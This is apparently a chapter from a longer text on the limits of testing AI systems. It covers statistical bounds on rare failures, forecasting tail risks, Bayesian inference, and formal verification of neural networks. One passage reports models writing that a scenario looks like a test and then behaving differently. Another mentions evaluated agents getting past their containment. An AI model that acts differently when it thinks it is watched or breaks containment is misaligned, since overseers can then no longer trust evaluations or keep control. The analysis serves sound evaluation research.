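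Kuhn and colleagues collected evidence on how many conditions must coincide before software fails. In 109 medical device recalls, testing every pair of settings would have detected 97% of the faults, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, more than 70% of the recorded failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six.

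If no fault needs more than four conditions, testers only have to cover every combination of values for any four settings. The device with 20 settings has about 48 million of these combinations, but each test covers 4,845 of them, so roughly 20,000 tests can cover them all.

This works much less well for language models. If each position in a 100-token prompt counts as a setting with 100,000 values, covering every pair takes at least 10 billion prompts, and covering every combination of four takes at least 10²⁰. Testers can choose coarser settings instead, such as the topic, the language and the layout. Similarly, when a quantity has many possible values, Kuhn and colleagues group them into classes and assume that software which handles one value correctly will handle the rest of its class. For a language model, this means assuming that the exact wording doesn't matter, which the model's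 sensitivity to small changes puts in doubt. A prompt is also a sequence, and Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may not suit software that depends on sequences of events.

Hahn and Rofin describe a bias towards low average sensitivity, which gives some hope that failures in language models also depend on a few conditions. But the bias doesn't rule out cases like the password check, where a tester would have almost no chance of finding the one input that matters.

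A system can have a huge number of possible inputs and still be testable. A kitchen scale can receive infinitely many weights, but the manufacturer doesn't need to try them all, because a scale that is right at 200 grams and at 300 grams will be about right at 250.

### What one test says about similar inputs

Software gives testers no such assurance. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, the computer scientist Parnas (1985) made this part of his case against the American plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. He had just resigned from a panel advising on the plan because he believed nobody could make its software trustworthy.

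Parnas writes that continuous functions describe most products of traditional engineering. Such a product "can contain no hidden surprises", he says, because small changes in its inputs always cause correspondingly small changes in its outputs. The blog Wordyard (2007) illustrates his point with a radio's volume knob. Someone who knows how loud the radio is at two positions of the knob can work out how loud it is in between.

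Suppose a beam bends by at most 2 millimetres more for each extra tonne of load. Engineers measure a bend of 15 millimetres at 10 tonnes and 18 millimetres at 12. At 11 tonnes the beam must bend by between 16 and 17 millimetres, even though nobody has tested that load.

Continuity alone wouldn't be enough for this. A continuous function can climb from 0 to 1,000 and back between two neighbouring tests without jumping. The engineers also need the limit of 2 millimetres per tonne. This is a Lipschitz constant, and it has to be fairly small to be useful. Parnas limits his claim to components within their normal operating range. A beam that has started to buckle may bend far more for each extra tonne.

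Software is different because a programmer can write a separate rule for any value. A program that correctly handles orders for 99 items and 101 items may still crash at 100. Parnas explains that engineers could test every state of early digital equipment because there were few. Computer chips have enormous numbers of states but consist mostly of copies of small circuits, which engineers can test exhaustively. Software also has enormous numbers of states but lacks this repetition. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue that software fails because of particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than excessive stress.

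Neural networks don't quite fit Parnas's description of software. A language model's internal calculations are continuous apart from rounding, but its inputs and outputs are discrete tokens. Parnas calls systems that mix continuous and discrete behaviour hybrid, and gives the example of an electrical circuit with a few diodes. Engineers can often verify a hybrid system by listing its discrete states and analysing the continuous behaviour within each one. This is practical because there are usually only a few states, whereas each possible prompt gives a language model a different starting point.

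The continuous part of the model also helps less than it would in a beam, because interpolation needs far more tests as more inputs vary. If an engineer tests each input at every tenth from 0 to 1, one input needs 11 tests, two need 121, and a hundred need about 10¹⁰⁴. The beam had one input, its load. A small MNIST picture has 784, and a prompt of 100 tokens, each represented by a vector of 3,000 numbers, has 300,000. So although a neural network is much more continuous than the programs Parnas had in mind, testers still can't interpolate its behaviour from a grid of tests.

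A passed test is still some evidence about similar inputs. The leading models in the study of clinical decisions mostly kept their answers when researchers reworded part of a case. If one of those models answers a short clinical question well, it will probably answer a paraphrase well too.

Whether probable success is good enough depends on the use. If 1,000 doctors describe the same case in their own words and 3% of the decisions differ from the usual one, 30 doctors get an unusual decision. The second premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. A passed test makes success on similar inputs more likely, but it cannot show that failures are extremely rare.

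### What a clean sample says about rare failures

If testers draw prompts at random from those that users will send, the share of failures in the sample estimates the share in actual use, no matter how differently the model responds to similar prompts. Opinion polls work the same way, and don't require pollsters to assume that people on the same street vote alike.

The difficulty is that a sample usually contains no examples of a very rare failure. Let p be the probability that the model fails on a randomly chosen prompt. The chance that it passes n independent tests is

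(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians commonly look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate is known as the rule of three.

| Tests passed without a failure | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
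|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.001 |

A model that passes 3,000 tests could still fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. The true number may be much lower, or even zero. But a model that fails 1,000 times in a million would have a 1 in 20 chance of passing all 3,000 tests, so the tests alone can't comfortably rule out that rate.

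The formula assumes independent tests, but the tests in many sets aren't independent. Suppose testers write 30 questions and reword each one 100 times. If rewording never changes the result, the 3,000 tests give only as much information as 30 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 1 in 10. When sensitivity is low, each test reveals more about similar inputs, so testing those inputs as well adds less information.

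*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, the distance would fall to about 64 million miles.

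Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a company would have to observe 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so around 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars are no worse than human drivers in that respect. Test driving can therefore answer some useful questions about safety, but it can't measure how often the cars kill people within a reasonable time.

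Targets in aviation are stricter still. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, although it formally excluded software faults. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system that should fail on no more than one in a billion ten-hour flights, or about once in 10 billion hours. With one copy being tested, the expected wait for a single failure is more than a million years. With 10,000 copies, it is still 114 years.

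The obvious reply is that engineers know more about a system than its test results. They may have built similar ones before, or used methods with a good record. Littlewood and Strigini accept this and calculate how much such knowledge would have to contribute. For an observer with no prior knowledge, they give the probability that a system survives a further time t after running for a time t₀ without failure as

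t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a one in ten chance of lasting another 9,000. An observer must already have seen a billion hours without failure to expect even odds of another billion. Prior knowledge can make up for less testing only if it is very strong. In another example, engineers who want even odds of a million hours without failure but can test for only 1,000 must essentially believe, before testing, that the system will last the million.

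Finding and fixing faults makes a system more reliable, but progress slows. In the records of one military control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the estimated average time between failures rose from 289 at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th, while total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 in the same units. Almost 12 times as much testing made the system less than four times as reliable, because the faults that occur most often tend to show up first. Any fix can also introduce a new fault.

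These results may seem too pessimistic for language models, since a chatbot doesn't have to be tested in real time. Butler and Finelli recognise that if a system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, their million years of testing shrink to 16 days. They thought this exception was of little use for flight control software, which handles ten or more inputs a second, but many language model tasks resemble the slow system. A developer who ran 1,000 prompts a second on many machines could finish 3 billion prompts in 35 days.

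Somebody would still have to decide whether each answer was acceptable. At one minute per answer, 3 billion answers would take a person about 5,700 years without a break. A second language model could judge them, but if it wrongly rejected one good answer in 10,000, people would have 300,000 false alarms to examine. Missed failures are worse. If the judge catches a random half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If it never recognises a certain kind of failure, no number of clean results puts an upper bound on how often that kind occurs.

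A language model used to judge another model's answers may well miss the failures that matter most. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs tended to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are difficult for any program. Similarly, a prompt that causes one language model to answer wrongly may also cause the judging model to miss the error.

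Looking back on their argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, write that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is now whether the simulation is faithful and whether the software that judges the outputs is correct. They add that the limit to what testing can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence that people require, and is not the same for every system, as some readers had taken them to mean. Even IEC 61508, an international safety standard that recommends statistical testing for critical software, acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

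Many uses of AI don't need to be as reliable as aviation. If a company can tolerate one bad answer in 100 from a program that suggests film titles, 300 random tests without a failure are reasonable evidence that the program is good enough. Rare failures become a problem when a single one does great harm, or when a system has so many users that even a low failure rate produces many failures.

### When use differs from the test

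All these calculations assume that the system and its use stay the same. If either changes, the upper bound may no longer apply. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Derek Jones (2025) quotes an exchange from a system safety mailing list in which Strigini defends the conclusion about self-driving cars and states this assumption explicitly.

A change in users can push a chatbot's failure rate above the bound found in testing, even if the model stays the same. Suppose 99.9% of requests to a chatbot are routine, and it fails on one in 100,000 of them. The other 0.1% are about drug interactions, and it fails on one in ten of those. Overall it fails on about 11 requests in 100,000, so it has a 72% chance of passing 3,000 random tests. If it passes, the developer would report an upper bound of one in 1,000, which is correct for its current users. If a hospital then adopts the chatbot and drug interactions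 rise to 5% of requests, the failure rate becomes about one in 200, five times the reported bound.

Littlewood and Strigini make the general point that software reliability is always specific to an environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and then calculate its reliability in a different one. Developers can reweight their results if they know how the mix of requests will change, as they would in the hospital example, but only for kinds of request that they identified and tested often enough to measure.

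Attackers are a harder problem because they don't choose prompts at random. If only one prompt in a billion makes a model reveal confidential data, ordinary users may never send it, but an attacker can search for it and share it with thousands of others. The failure rate in ordinary use is then almost useless for predicting the failure rate under attack. Parnas had the same concern about missile defence. The software would have to recognise weapons and decoys whose characteristics nobody could know beforehand, and the enemy could change some of them on the day of the battle.

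Testers can search for prompts that cause failures, as an attacker would. This usually finds more faults than random sampling for the same effort. But if the search finds nothing, testers can't apply the rule of three, because they didn't draw their prompts at random from those that real attackers would use. They know only that they couldn't break the system with the methods and time they had.

Developers also change systems after testing them, as they did with the Grok update. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence of reliability applies only to the exact configuration tested. If the developer changes the model, the prompt, a tool or the documents that the system consults, the old evidence may no longer be valid, and the affected parts need new tests. The way the parts interact can also cause a failure, even when no individual part appears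 to have failed. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

Surely a small update doesn't make all the earlier evidence worthless. Often it doesn't, but developers need some way to judge how much carries over. In traditional engineering, a new part may affect only the components around it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no accepted measure of how similar two versions are. A developer can use its record with earlier updates, but they show that a short record supports only a modest claim. If n independent projects have all met their target, and the observer had no opinion beforehand, the estimated chance that the next will meet it too is

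(n + 1) / (n + 2)

By this formula, a developer whose first eight updates all succeeded could be 90% confident in the ninth. That may be enough for a minor product, but it is far below what a critical system needs.

A model can also respond to signs that it is being tested, such as a scenario that is tidier than real work or uses obviously invented names. During 2025 and 2026, AI developers and outside evaluators reported that some leading models had written in their reasoning that a scenario looked like a test, and that the models sometimes behaved differently when they had written this. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, though it doesn't require awareness in the human sense. A model can learn to respond to such signs if training rewards different behaviour in contexts that look different.

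A model that writes "this may be a test" may not have changed its behaviour as a result. To find out, researchers have to add or remove signs of testing while keeping the task the same. The effect could go either way, since an artificial scenario might provoke failures that would never happen in ordinary work. But if behaviour depends on these signs, running more of the same tests won't show how often the model fails in real use. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 real uses but never when the signs are present. Three million tests without a failure would give an upper bound of one in a million, which is a thousand times lower than the real failure rate.

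Taking test prompts from records of real conversations reduces this problem for chatbots. The problem is harder to reduce for agents, because a test that gives them access to real systems can do real damage. Pan and colleagues mention cybersecurity evaluations in which agents affected real systems, either by getting past their containment or by using connections that were open to them. The usual safeguards had been weakened or switched off for those evaluations, so the tests also differed from normal use. Testing without safeguards shows what the model can do, but not how often the complete system will fail with them in place.

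### What follows from a clean test

A single failed test proves that a system can fail, provided the tester judged the result correctly. A set of tests with no failures can put an upper bound on how often the system fails, but only if the tests are independent random draws from the expected use, the tester can reliably recognise a failure, and neither the system nor its use changes afterwards. That bound is above zero however many tests there are, so passing them all can't show that the system never fails.

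Sensitivity plays a limited part in this argument. The rule of three does not depend on how failures are arranged, so it would give the same bound for a completely smooth model whose failures were all in one small region. Sensitivity matters for predicting which prompts will fail. If failures occur in one region, a few failed tests may reveal where it is, and the developer can block that topic. If they are scattered among prompts that look almost the same as safe ones, the developer may know the overall failure rate accurately and still be unable to tell whether the next prompt is safe.

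Showing that a system has no failures requires either a mathematical proof or a test of every possible input. Testing every input is possible if the system is restricted enough. Suppose a shop's website lets customers pick one of 12 questions about one of 40 products and puts their choice into a fixed prompt, so that there are only 480 possible prompts. If the shop also uses greedy decoding and software that repeats its calculations exactly, its staff can read all 480 answers before any customer does. The shop could then store those answers and show them to customers without running the model again.

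## What statistics and proofs can establish about untested inputs

Most AI systems accept far more prompts than the shop's 480, so predicting how a system will handle the untested ones requires statistics or proof. A statistical forecast assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones. A proof doesn't need that assumption, but it does need an exact definition of which inputs it covers and which outputs are unacceptable.

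### Forecasting the worst prompt from a small test

If a model fails on none of 1,000 test prompts, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate of about 3 in 1,000. This bound is the same however close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from the same prompts by measuring how close the model came to failing on each one.

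A model that samples its tokens at random may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. Jones, Tong and colleagues call the probability that a prompt produces a particular behaviour its elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same prompt. For one exact sentence, they can instead multiply the model's probabilities for each token, which takes a single run and works even when the probability is too small to show up in a sample.

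Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Q(1,000), for example, is roughly the highest probability testers should expect among 1,000 prompts. The task is to estimate Q(n) when n is much larger than the number of prompts tested.

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample gets bigger. For many kinds of data, the highest values approach a standard pattern called the Gumbel distribution. The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). If the highest scores follow the Gumbel pattern, then for large n

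score of Q(n) = c + d × log n

where c and d are constants. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

In terms of probabilities, the line means that log Q(n) shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in n. Suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is that it will shrink by a third at each further step:

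| Number of prompts | Exponent | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 1 in 15 |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen no failures.

To check the method, Jones, Tong and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 86% of the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000.

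The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of these large errors probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average difference between forecast and truth was below 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

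These forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed sentence, but a model can reveal the same information in many wordings. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers therefore sampled 100 to 500 answers per request and searched them for a keyword indicating that information. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

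A harmful answer can also become likely over many prompts, even if no single prompt is likely to produce one. If each of 500,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is over 99%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues tested the method on deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test. They think it could extend to billions of prompts, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is six orders of magnitude, twice as far as they checked. They also assumed that deployment prompts would be of the same kind as the test prompts, which would not be true if attackers adapted to the model's answers. Because the line depends on only ten points, a different sample of test prompts can change the forecast considerably.

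The method also works only for failures that the test prompts nearly produced. In the earlier password check, for example, testers can't infer the accepted string from the rejected ones. Similarly, if a model misbehaves only when it reads one exact phrase, the elicitation probabilities of other prompts need not rise as testers try more of them.

### Estimating the probability of a rare answer

Forecasts of this kind need an elicitation probability for each test prompt, and estimating small probabilities by direct sampling takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number needed with importance sampling, an old technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They sample from a version of the model that they have deliberately made unsafe, then correct the estimate to account for the change.

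Each harmful answer from the unsafe version counts according to how much less likely the original model was to write it. With k sampled answers, the estimate is

(1/k) × sum over harmful answers of (probability under the original ÷ probability under the unsafe version)

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version does so half the time. In the simplest case, every harmful answer is 5,000 times less likely under the original. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful and each counts as 1/5,000, so the estimate is 250 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the researchers had sampled 500 answers from the original model, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

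Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by comparing the model's internal vectors on safe and unsafe examples, then adding the average difference to those vectors while the model generates text. Adding a larger multiple of this difference produces more harmful answers, but it also makes the model less like the original, which makes the estimates noisier. So they either blend the unsafe version's token probabilities with the original's, or use the unsafe version for only the first few tokens and the original for the rest. They choose the settings by trying them on a tenth of the test questions.

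One study tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests that used no tricks to get round the models' training. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 answers per request with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

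A second language model decided which answers were harmful, and its mistakes matter more with so many answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if the tested model always refused. It must have been more accurate than that on Olmo's answers, but it may have been less accurate on other models' answers.

The method also detects sensitivity to wording that ordinary tests miss. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, none of them meant to get round the safety training. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. When Phi-4 was asked "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?", the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million. It was 19% for the rewording most likely to get a harmful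 answer, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread".

That example compares the original wording with the worst of 25 rewordings, so it overstates the effect of a typical rewording. Some of the estimates are also hard to trust. One is 5 in a trillion, which nobody could check with 10,000 samples. Importance sampling gives the right value on average, but if the unsafe version of the model seldom writes the particular harmful answers that the original model would, most individual estimates will be too low.

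A tester who reads one answer per prompt would miss many of these shifts. If rewording a prompt raises the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in 1,000, the model still refuses nearly every time. A developer with a billion users would notice the difference, because if each user sent the prompt once, the rewording would raise the expected number of harmful answers from 1,000 to one million.

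Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to forecast the worst probabilities among the rest, and the forecasts were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request probably had versions in both parts. The test is therefore better evidence about new wordings of familiar requests than about new kinds of request. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

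### Combining test results with a cautious belief

Bayesian statistics can combine test results with what engineers already know about a system. Engineers express that knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before testing, and then update it with the test results. But few engineers could defend a complete prior. They might reasonably say they are 90% sure a car meets its design target, but not how probable every possible death rate is. When a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on how the prior spreads probability across those rates, so a prior chosen for mathematical convenience can create false confidence.

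*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. Engineers state only the prior beliefs they can defend. Of all the priors consistent with those beliefs, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system.

In the main example, a company wants to be 95% confident that its self-driving cars cause no more than the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It designed the cars to be 100 times safer than human drivers and is 90% sure, before any road tests, that it succeeded. The most cautious prior gives a 90% probability that the cars only just meet the design target and a 10% probability that they are only just worse than human drivers. Assigning that 10% to much worse cars would be less cautious, because such cars would soon kill someone, which would expose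 the problem.

The odds that the cars are safe therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Driving without a death has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. If ε is the target rate per mile and p the human rate, n miles without a death multiply the odds by about

e^((p − ε)n)

The odds rise by a factor of 2.1 after 69 million miles, compared with the 275 million miles needed when the company uses only its test results. If the company had been just 10% sure at the start, the odds would have to rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

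The two mileage figures correspond to different kinds of confidence. Cars less safe than human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of passing a 275-million-mile test. If cars pass a 69-million-mile test, someone who accepts the prior would assign a 95% probability to their being at least as safe as human drivers.

A company might accept one failure in 1,000 miles from a vehicle used on a farm or in a factory. If the company were already 90% confident that the vehicle met a target of one failure in 10,000 miles, about 830 miles without a failure would be enough, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three.

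The company also can never use this method to claim that the cars are safer than the design target, however far they drive without a death, because the engineers' prior includes no belief about anything safer. Deaths greatly increase the driving needed. To show that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers after 43 deaths, the company would need about 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion in the usual calculation.

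Zhao and colleagues also consider what happens when a company updates its software. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death. If engineers are 99% sure that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If they are only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. That is more than the old version needed, because the engineers began 90% sure that the old version met a very strict target, whereas they have only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse than the old.

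These calculations assume that what happens in one mile is independent of what happens in the others. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relaxes this assumption and finds, oddly, that some failures can allow confidence to grow to near certainty. A plausible reason is that an unbroken run of successes might be one success repeated, as with 100 rewordings of the same question. Mixed results make that less likely.

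A prior of 90% is hard to justify for a language model. In the car example, much of the confidence comes from a simple backup system that engineers can check by ordinary methods, such as one that stops the car safely. A developer with no comparable reason for confidence would have to start from something like the 10% prior and would need more testing than the rule of three suggests.

### Predictable totals and predictable tasks

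A system's behaviour can be predictable over many uses even when no single use is. If a model independently has a 2% chance of getting each of 10,000 questions wrong, nobody can predict which ones it will miss, but the number of errors will nearly always fall between about 170 and 230. An insurer could set a price using that range. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar regularity in training: a language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers use more data and computing power, so they can forecast it before building the model.

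An average success rate is little help to someone deciding whether to trust a single answer. One illustration uses six imaginary self-driving cars that all have the same average success rate of 62.5%. One car's success depends on how winding the road is, another's on how thick the fog is, and two others' on both. The last two follow no simple pattern. A passenger in the first car can look at a map and decide whether to take the bus, but a passenger in either of the last two knows only that the chance of success is 62.5%.

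A system's validity envelope is the set of conditions in which users can expect it to work. Formally, it is the largest part of the expected use in which average performance is above a chosen level and a predictor can forecast that performance with less than a chosen error. The predictor can be a person, the model's own confidence, or a separate program trained on past results.

One such program predicted whether versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would succeed at reformatting data. Rejecting every task to which the program gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. Accuracy was 69.2% on the remaining tasks, compared with 55.2% on all tasks. GPT-3's own confidence was a slightly better predictor, but using it requires running the model first.

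Knowing the features of a task can improve forecasts of an AI agent's success only slightly. In a competition between AI agents in simulated mazes, forecasts based only on each agent's overall success rate had an error of 0.176, measured as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result. Adding the size, distance and position of the reward reduced the error to 0.154.

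Sensitivity to wording limits how well a predictor can forecast whether a model will succeed on a prompt. A predictor that uses only the prompt's topic and length gives the same forecast for two equally long wordings of the same question. If the model fails on one and succeeds on the other, the predictor can at best give their average success rate. A predictor that uses the exact wording would have to learn the same fine distinctions that make the model hard to predict. Predictors are most useful when failures depend on something visible beforehand, such as the subject, the language or the number of steps in the task.

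### Proving a property for a whole region

Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs at once. The verifier specifies a region of inputs and a property of the output, then either proves that the property holds everywhere in the region or finds a counterexample. For an image classifier, the region might contain every picture whose pixels are all within 1% of those in a given photograph, and the property might be that the label stays the same.

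Many networks consist of weighted sums and ReLUs, functions that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. Take a network with one input x and two hidden nodes, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and let the output be their sum. Suppose we want to prove that the output stays below 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1. Each node can reach 1, so adding their maximum values shows only that the output is at most 2.

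Splitting the problem into two cases solves it. If x is zero or positive, ReLU(−x) is zero and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, ReLU(x) is zero and the output is −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover the region, so the property holds for every input in it, including those nobody has tried.

Each ReLU can double the number of cases to check, so a network with n ReLUs may require 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is therefore quick to check, but no known method is guaranteed to find one, or show that none exists, in a reasonable time for every large network.

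Verification is hard because ReLU networks can represent logic puzzles. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) equals 1 when either is 1, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting x from 1 gives "not x". A network can combine many such conditions so that its output reaches a certain value only if all of them are true. A method that could always verify networks quickly could therefore solve any such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

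NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and practical ones can be much easier. Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. For example, they proved that a network would always report no conflict when the other aircraft was far enough away. Their program splits ReLUs into cases only when it has to, which let it ignore many of them.

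Since then, a yearly competition has compared verification programs on a common set of problems. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower limits for the values in each layer. If the limits are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. It can handle transformers, and the 2026 problem sets included networks based on a vision transformer and on VGG-16, an image classifier much larger than the aircraft networks.

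The difficulty of a proof depends on the size of the input region as well as the size of the network. In a tiny region, most ReLUs stay on the same side of zero and need no splitting, so a proof about a large network may cover only very small changes to one picture. The competition allows a total of six hours for each set of problems, on one rented computer, so its results don't show what a developer could achieve with a large budget.

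Rounding is also a problem for proofs about neural networks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their results. When a network only just satisfies or violates a property, one program may find a counterexample that disappears when another program runs the same network. The organisers therefore fix one version of the software as the reference and treat output differences of up to 0.0001 separately. They admit that this makes the results repeatable but does not settle which result is correct in borderline cases.

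The verification programs can also have faults. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a correct one. Anyone who relies on a proof also relies on the program that produced it, and on the deployed network's arithmetic being close enough to that of the network the program analysed.

### Randomized smoothing

As of 2019, exact verification had not been shown to work on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter avoided this problem in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) by building a new classifier that is easier to analyse. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the most common label.

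Let σ be the typical size of the noise in each input number, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier keeps its label for every change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the input numbers. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. 90% of the area under the curve lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

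The proof works because a small change to the image barely moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. The old cloud and the new one overlap, so a network that usually gives one label in the old cloud can't suddenly give a different one throughout the new cloud. In the worst possible case, a change of size d reduces the probability of the most common label to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

In the same example, a change of 0.3 can lower the probability from 90% to 75% at worst. A change of 0.64 could lower it to 50%, at which point the prediction can switch to the other label. The proof requires no assumptions about the network inside, so it applies whether that network has a million parameters or a trillion.

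Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each size of change, they chose the noise level that gave the best results:

| Size of change | Correct and guaranteed | Correct without a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The guarantees cover only small changes. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour photograph by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, gives a total change of about 1.5. Most of the photographs had no guarantee for a change that large, although people would not see it.

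The guarantee is also partly statistical, because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network. The researchers estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph, which took 110 seconds, and accepted a chance of up to 0.1% that a stated guarantee was wrong. Guarantees against larger changes soon become impractical, because covering changes of up to four times σ takes about 100,000 copies even if every copy gets the same label.

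The theorem covers only the smoothed classifier, so a company that proves its stability and then deploys the original network has no guarantee about the network it deployed. The smoothed classifier's answer may also be stable but wrong. Tramèr and colleagues attacked models that had proofs of stability and showed that a small change can alter what a picture shows without changing the model's answer.

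### Why a small distance doesn't cover paraphrase

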